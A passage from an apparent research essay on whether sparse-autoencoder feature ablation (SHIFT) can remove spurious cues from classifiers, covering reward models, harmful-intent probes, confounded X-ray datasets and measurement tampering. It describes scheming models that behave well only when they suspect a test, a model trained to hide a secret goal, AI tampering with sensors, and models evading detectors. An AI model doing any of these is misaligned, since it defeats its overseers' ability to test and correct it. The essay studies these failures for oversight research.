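With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer depends on the direction $C$. This is essentially linear concept erasure, applied to the weights instead of the data. The method uses labelled preferences to choose a $\lambda$ that changes the scores substantially while reducing accuracy only slightly. On a new dataset, it applies the edits for the attributes that most influence the scores, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

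Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. The gain was 18.0 points on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and 6.9 points on a third benchmark. These results beat the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines by 4.1, 13.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. Language models trained with an edited reward model were also less wordy and less sycophantic, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5.

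These are probably the most useful results of any study here, and the baselines are strong. But Liu and colleagues had a large set of labelled preferences and rewrites that isolate each attribute, which the original test forbids. For length, the encoder may not even be necessary, since a developer could compute $C$ from word counts. Methods based only on training are also improving. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the parts of a representation that should affect the score from those that shouldn't. With a spurious prefix in the training data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points on familiar data, while the paper reports a much smaller loss for its own model.

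It is also unclear whether length is spurious at all. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two ways of suppressing length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. It also warns that correcting one bias can shift training pressure onto others, and names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. SHIFT's instruction to remove *everything* irrelevant might avoid this in principle, but someone would have to judge whether each feature is irrelevant to a good answer, which is much harder than judging whether it is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse.

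### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Two studies from 2025 instead tested whether classifiers built from SAE features rely less on spurious cues in the first place. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma-2 9B. They expected a probe limited to a few interpretable features to be less likely to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation.

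The training data mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, text designed to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous task, such as counting its words. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples with four jailbreaks and two innocuous tasks, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocuous tasks.

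The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary probe got 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, and it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

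This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than usual on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the drop on new prompts to 0.039.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks to test whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five standard methods improves results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no overall advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. On eight tasks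 where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, such as by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes.

The measured advantage of SAE probes depends heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that combined information from all the tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using a more suitable method, the figure fell to 8.7%.

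Both teams did find SAE features helpful for *noticing* spurious cues. In the DeepMind data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and one of the best features for separating them from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for full stops could distinguish AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

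Nobody had planted these cues, so this is better evidence than the biography experiment for the claim that SHIFT works on cues nobody suspects. But again, a simple method could do the same. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues say that with linear probes alone they might never have noticed the question marks unless they had read the data, but they accept that running the probe over general text would probably have worked for them too.

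### The dispute over the negative results

DeepMind's team moved away from basic research on SAEs after these and other failures. Marks objected that the probing experiments don't test the use of interpretability he believes in. A sparse probe keeps the features that best fit the training labels, even if they are unrelated to the task. In his view, this tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into readable features. A fair test would let a person allow or forbid features based on what they mean.

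The biography task supports him. A sparse probe trained on the ambiguous set would probably pick the features for "she" and "he" first, since they predict the labels so well. It would then fail on male nurses, but that failure would not show whether a person could have used the same features to fix the classifier.

Neel Nanda, an author of both studies, answers that developers care about detecting harmful intent, so if ordinary probes can do it and SAE features can't, this counts against SAEs. He would have been happy with a result that was only slightly worse, but a clear gap suggests to him that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He says the probing result was only one factor in his change of mind, along with other failed applications and the known defects of SAEs, and that his team disagrees about how much weight it deserves. The few successes seemed contrived to him, and he thinks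 good uses should be easier to find if SAEs are as powerful as people hoped. Smith and colleagues similarly say that the clear wins over baselines mostly come from "somewhat niche or contrived settings".

Marks accepts that some of this evidence counts against SAEs. But when a method that doesn't use interpretability performs better, he mainly concludes that the task had less need for interpretability of any kind. He also thinks researchers have often chosen tasks where they had little reason to expect interpretability to help.

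Marks seems right on the narrow point, and Smith and colleagues partly concede it, since in hindsight they are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on new jailbreaks. But Nanda's point about missing concepts also matters for SHIFT, which can only remove a cue that the SAE has isolated. The SAEs in these experiments apparently had no small set of features that captured harmful intent well, and sycophancy might be just as hard to isolate.

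Kantamneni and colleagues ran one small experiment of the kind Marks asks for, using language models as judges. They took three tasks on which SAE probes performed poorly when the inputs were changed, and the eight features that best separated the classes in each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance and was told to put spurious ones last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. For the third task, they report a rise of 0.077 but conclude that all eight features are needed, so the change was presumably a fall.

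These gains are small compared with what the probes had lost. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the changed inputs were in French. The top-ranked feature was described as "mentions of living rooms", but its AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A judge going by that description would not have seen the problem. SHIFT could have a similar problem if a judge removed a feature for "women" that covered only some of the ways a text can refer to them.

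But this wasn't much of a test of SHIFT, because spurious features weren't the main reason the probes failed. The DeepMind data would have made a better test, since it contained a strong cue that the team hadn't planted. The team removed that cue and others like it by editing the prompts, which helped both kinds of probe and, as they point out, had much the same effect as pruning spurious features. They could also have left the prompts alone, ablated the question-mark feature, and retrained the ordinary probe on the edited activations. Comparing the result with a probe trained on the cleaned prompts would have shown whether SHIFT's approach works on a cue that arose by accident.

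## How often unconfounded labels are unobtainable in practice

DeepMind's team dealt with its accidental question-mark cue by editing the prompts, and most developers would do something similar. To repair the data, developers need to find or generate inputs in which the cue and the intended signal disagree, and label them correctly. If they can do both, ordinary retraining will probably be enough. SHIFT becomes attractive when they can't, but it only helps if a person would recognise the cue among the model's features, which is easier if they already know what to look for.

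The table gives rough answers for the biographies and for five more realistic cases.

| Case | Can anyone get unconfounded inputs? | Can anyone label them? | Is the cue known? | Would a person recognise it among the features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and professors | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pneumonia X-rays from different hospitals | usually | yes | after a test at another hospital | partly |
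| COVID-19 X-rays from mismatched sources | yes, after a delay | yes | often not at first | partly |
| Truth against what people believe | yes | not where it matters | yes | probably not |
| Sensors that a model can tamper with | yes | sometimes, at a cost | yes | probably |
| A model that behaves well only if it suspects a test | perhaps not | usually | in outline | perhaps |

### Pneumonia and the hospital

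Marks's pneumonia example is a simplified version of a real study. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the 42,396 Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the 112,120 NIH images.

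That difference makes the hospital a very useful cue. Based on the figures above, a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have an AUC of about 0.86. The network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

The team found the problem by testing the network on images from Indiana. To check whether it could be using the hospital as a cue, they also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital. Then they trained a network on subsets of the images in which pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, and it did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training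 hospital as at the other, scores rose on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

The confound appeared only when the team pooled images from the two hospitals, and a better mixture of existing images fixed the problem.

The team could do this because the confounding was far from perfect. About 19% of the images break the rule that Mount Sinai means pneumonia and NIH means no pneumonia, including roughly 28,000 Mount Sinai images without pneumonia and 1,300 NIH images with it. In Waterbirds, 5% of images break the corresponding rule.

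In Marks's version, every pneumonia image comes from hospital A and every other image from hospital B. He says fixing this might mean moving sick patients between hospitals at great expense. That seems too pessimistic, because a hospital that X-rays people for suspected pneumonia will also X-ray many who turn out not to have it, as Mount Sinai did, and the developer could ask hospital A for those images. The problem would be harder if hospital A were an isolation hospital, or if privacy rules allowed it to share only a fixed set of old images. Such cases surely exist, but the famous study isn't one.

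### COVID-19 collections with separate sources

Some datasets built in 2020 came much closer to being perfectly ambiguous. Researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on X-rays often took the positive images from a new public collection and the negative ones from an older archive, so the source of an image predicted its label perfectly.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) examined 62 papers in detail for *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. One popular set of COVID-negative images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID patients were mostly adults, so a classifier trained on both could do very well by recognising small children.

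In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2021) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those on whole images. A high score on these datasets is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier can detect the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that classifiers that looked accurate on data from familiar sources failed at new hospitals. They used methods for explaining networks to see what the classifiers relied on, and found cues such as the text markers on an X-ray and the position of the patient. These methods helped to diagnose the problem, but the obvious way to fix it was still to collect better data.

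Unconfounded data was obtainable in principle from the start, because hospitals with COVID patients also X-rayed other people, and a laboratory test could supply the label. The early datasets were perfectly confounded because researchers were in a hurry and used what was public. A developer in March 2020 who couldn't wait for better images was temporarily in roughly the position that SHIFT assumes.

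SHIFT probably would not have worked well for that developer. A radiologist could probably recognise a feature for a letter in the corner of an X-ray, and perhaps one for a child's ribcage, but might not recognise one for the way a particular scanner processes contrast. The developer would also need an autoencoder trained on varied X-rays, so that disease and source get separate features. Anyone with that many varied X-rays could probably find and label some that don't follow the spurious correlation.

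### Truth and what people believe

The other cases come from AI safety, where the concern is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* describes three kinds of model that could all seem to perform well in training. A "Saint" has the goals its developers want. A "Sycophant" seeks short-term approval in ways that turn out badly later. A "Schemer" performs well because this gives it more opportunities to pursue its own goals later.

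Developers would lack different kinds of data for each of these models. One commenter on Marks's 2024 proposal pointed out that a model may already be behaving badly in ways people can't recognise, or may behave well now and go wrong later, on rare or unfamiliar inputs. A Sycophant could already be giving wrong answers that people like, in which case developers have plenty of inputs but no reliable labels. With a Schemer, developers might easily recognise the bad behaviour but be unable to produce the inputs that trigger it.

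Unconfounded labels are also unobtainable for Marks's pair of classifiers from the theory section, one for truth and one for what clever people believe. Collecting more statements doesn't help, because nobody can identify the ones that clever people get wrong.

Developers can include statements that most people believe but specialists know to be false, and label them correctly. A classifier that reports popular opinion would then fail, but one that reports what specialists believe would still pass. Better specialists could correct more labels, but a classifier that reports their beliefs would pass too. This is a real obstruction, unlike the one in the X-ray example, because the shortage comes from the limits of human knowledge.

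It is also where Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely, because the features would be as hard to tell apart as the classifiers. Naming a feature from the passages where it is active amounts to studying the feature's inputs and outputs, even though the method was supposed to avoid relying on the model's own.

Marks suggests naming features by their role in the model's computation. A feature that gets its input from features about people and their opinions probably represents belief, even if it is active on exactly the same statements as a feature for truth. He and his colleagues had already catalogued thousands of circuits that could be used for this, but he calls that work slapdash and admits that some of the behaviours it covers may not be real. It is not yet known whether such a catalogue helps anyone name a feature.

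One reader thought an easier warning sign might be a classifier using a feature for how clever the questioner is to decide its answer, and not just the wording. This would detect a model that adjusts its answers to each person, but not one that always reports the beliefs of the same imaginary expert, because that model needn't represent anything about the questioner.

### Sensors that a model can tamper with

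Marks prefers a more tractable case, *measurement tampering*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* introduces its main problem with the SmartVault, a building whose AI-controlled security system protects a diamond from theft. Suppose the developers train a classifier to predict whether the diamond is safe from a description of events, and take the labels from the vault's cameras. If nobody interferes with the cameras, "the diamond is there" and "the cameras show the diamond" give the same labels. The labels differ when someone, perhaps the AI itself, puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens.

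Marks thinks solving this case would be almost as useful as solving the truth problem in general. It should also be easier, because a classifier that predicts what the cameras show has to represent cameras, while a classifier for the diamond doesn't need to. He thinks that if interpretability is useful for anything, it should be able to determine whether a classifier's answer depended on its representation of cameras.

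But a good classifier might use the cameras too. A man covering the lens before he walks to the pedestal is strong evidence of a theft, and a developer who ablates every camera feature would lose that evidence. The person reading the features must therefore judge how the classifier uses them, which is harder than judging whether they concern cameras. Gender in the biography task doesn't raise this difficulty, because it doesn't predict profession in the balanced set.

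The autoencoder also has to have learned the relevant features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The share could be different for a language model, since real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, and a topic as common as cameras is probably more likely to have a feature. Still, the list of features may be incomplete, so a person who finds no camera feature can't conclude that the classifier ignores cameras.

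*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets for testing methods on this problem. Each dataset includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A method gets a trusted set, in which the measurements are accurate, and an untrusted set, in which some may have been tampered with. When every measurement indicates that the outcome occurred, the method has to decide whether it really did. The team's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the maximum possible performance.

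The method is allowed to use the untrusted inputs but not their true labels, so this is the relaxed version of Marks's problem. In 2024 he wanted interpretability methods to achieve the best result on this benchmark, and said he would worry about the field if they couldn't. The benchmark would test SHIFT much better than another pair of professions would, because the cue is a relation between events and sensors, and deleting a list of words can't remove it.

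A developer who wants to know whether a diamond is still in its vault can send someone to look. Even if each visit is expensive, a few dozen visits to randomly chosen vaults would provide disambiguating data, as long as tampering is reasonably common. True labels become unobtainable if tampering is rare and subtle, or if the outcome is something nobody can inspect, such as whether complicated software contains a hidden flaw. In those cases, the features may also be harder to name.

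### Models that behave well because they suspect a test

A Schemer is hard to test because the model must believe that the test is a real opportunity. The model could even wait for evidence that no tester can forge. The traditional example, which Marks repeats, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number so large that a model could take its factors as a sign that it was in the far future.

Marks proposes getting around this by changing what the model believes. Suppose the model misbehaves only if it has an opportunity and believes the opportunity is real. Testers can provide the opportunity in the prompt and alter the model's activations to suppress any suspicion that it is fake. If the model then misbehaves, they have observed behaviour that no prompt could elicit.

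In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a harmless behavior. They trained a language model to add type hints, optional notes about data types in Python code, more often when it identified its situation as a test. They then steered its activations with a direction computed from the model before this training. The steered model acted as if it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

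This is encouraging, partly because a developer could compute the direction without knowing what the later training had done. But the team had planted the behaviour, so it knew what a successful result would be. A real Schemer might represent its suspicion differently from the original model. And nobody had to read features to find the direction, so by Marks's strict definition interpretability contributed little to the result.

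Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. The researchers therefore suppressed the model's internal representations related to evaluation and fake scenarios, then reran tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some tests but remained fairly uncommon.

The increase in bad behaviour suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was. But suppressing a representation can also damage a model in ways unrelated to suspicion, so the increase isn't conclusive unless edits of similar size in other directions have less effect. The good behaviour that remained is harder to interpret. The model might also behave well in real use, or the edit might have left some of its suspicion intact.

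### The dispute over whether the situation arises

People who know this work disagree about how much these cases matter. Marks guesses that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems. He thinks most of the value comes from overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no available data isolate the part that matters.

A reader replied that the problem probably won't arise in practice if developers can put significant effort into creating the data, as they presumably would into interpretability. This objection is fair, because researchers often compare a carefully built interpretability method with whatever data happen to be at hand. Rewriting the biographies, for example, would take far less effort than training an autoencoder.

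Marks claims only that a structural obstacle sometimes prevents people from getting better data, and he advises those outside research to try for it first. He also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful, which partly answers the concern about effort. If he is right, interpretability needn't take much effort. A developer whose model already has public autoencoders, as Gemma does, could start reading features the same day.

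Sometimes unconfounded data are unavailable because the rules of an experiment exclude them. In one of Marks's examples, developers want a model to learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious, which can happen as a side effect of such training. The challenge forbids any change to the training data, but a developer could presumably mix in examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Ablating chosen directions during training made the model up to ten times less misaligned than standard training did. This result shows that the method works on a richer problem than classification, but it is little evidence of how often unconfounded data are unobtainable in practice.

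Researchers also disagree about what autoencoders are good for. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think this distinction explains much of the conflict between positive and negative results.

If they are right, an autoencoder would be more useful for the COVID collections than for the biographies, because nobody at first knew all the ways the sources differed. A developer could read the features, discover that the classifier responds to children, and find X-rays of healthy adults. The autoencoder would then guide data collection instead of replacing it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could identify spurious correlations about as well.

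Nobody seems to have counted how often developers face perfect confounding that they can't fix. The medical examples seem to support the sceptical reader, because the data either already existed or were obtained with time and some extra work. I expect this is usually true for ordinary classifiers too, with exceptions for closed archives and rare conditions.

The reader's argument is weaker for truth and for Schemers, because more effort won't produce labels that nobody knows how to assign, or a situation that the model will reliably treat as real. But in these cases SHIFT is either likely to fail or untested. SHIFT needs a cue that people can't separate from the intended feature with data but can recognise inside the model. Measurement tampering is the best candidate so far.

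### Checking a repair without a balanced set

A developer who can't get unconfounded labels would also have trouble telling whether ablating features had worked. The biography experiments measure success by scores on the balanced set, and this developer has no such set.

The toy example from the theory section shows how little the ambiguous set reveals. The original rule answers "nurse" when $x_1 + 2x_2$ is positive, where $x_1$ measures nursing words and $x_2$ female words. Suppose an ablation leaves only a share $r$ of the gender measurement. The score becomes

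$$x_1 + 2r\,x_2 = y + 4r\,z + n_1 + 2r\,n_2,$$

and the accuracies on the two halves of the balanced set are

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 4r}{\sqrt{1 + 4r^2}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - 4r}{\sqrt{1 + 4r^2}}\right).$$

| Share of gender measurement left | Female nurses and male professors | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 24.0% |
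| 25% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| 0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −10% (the edit overshoots) | 72.2% | 91.5% |

The developer sees only the middle column, which falls as the repair improves and keeps falling when the edit goes too far, so it doesn't show where to stop. An edit that only added noise to the score could also bring the column down to 84.1%, but male nurses and female professors would then be at 27.4%, and the classifier would still rely on gender.

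Retraining wouldn't resolve this. In this example, a new probe would give a larger weight to whatever remained of the gender measurement, and its accuracy on the ambiguous set would return to 98.7%, which a developer might mistake for a good sign.

Real methods have several settings that a developer must choose. In Chanin's audit, the number of ablated features that gave the best score ranged from 50 to 500 across four public autoencoders. Without a balanced set, the developer would have to guess this number.

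People outside the team may be even harder to convince. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals, even from a method with very good theoretical and empirical support, is unlikely to persuade enough people to take strong and costly action unless it is backed by behaviour that humans can understand. The essay is about proving that a model is dangerous, but the same difficulty applies to proving that a classifier is repaired. A hospital would want to see results on patients, and a list of ablated features with plausible names probably wouldn't satisfy it.

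The essay argues that internal methods are still useful. They can help people find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, explain a suspicious action that people have already seen, or take precautions if they trust the methods. The attempts to suppress a model's suspicion of tests fit the first use, since they aim to produce behaviour that anyone can inspect. The essay warns testers against pushing too hard, because enough optimisation might make almost any model look misaligned.

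Such methods can work poorly even when there is something to find. Marks describes a test of "fuzzing" on a model from the audit of hidden objectives mentioned earlier. Fuzzing adds noise to a model's activations in the hope that it will reveal what it otherwise wouldn't. At the best noise level, the model revealed its secret goal in about 0.7% of its answers to probing questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% without noise. Marks doesn't consider this a large improvement, though he notes that the model had been trained specifically not to reveal the goal. Someone who didn't already know the goal might well overlook seven revealing answers in a thousand.

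The essay also expresses hope for detectors that are robust enough, and easy enough to run, for developers to use while improving their training methods. One commenter worried that optimising against a detector would produce models whose faults the detector can no longer find. SHIFT could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A developer who tries many edits and keeps the one whose remaining features look cleanest may end up with a classifier that still carries the cue in a form nobody can read, such as the autoencoder's error term.

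A developer can partly solve this problem by rehearsing on similar tasks with planted cues and balanced test sets, choosing the settings there, and then applying them unchanged to the real task. For X-rays, the planted cue might be a small mark in the corner of every positive image. For a classifier of true statements, the developer could use questions that specialists can answer, hide the specialists' answers, and have less informed people provide the labels. These rehearsals would show whether the method works on cues like the planted ones, but the real cue may be different. A scanner's noise pattern, for example, may be much harder to isolate than a mark in the corner.

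A few real labels would be more useful, because the earlier calculation showed that ten people who break the correlation are usually enough to check a repair, though too few to retrain on. SHIFT is therefore most practical for a developer who can find a few disambiguating examples but not hundreds, such as one with X-rays from ten patients at a hospital not represented in the training set.
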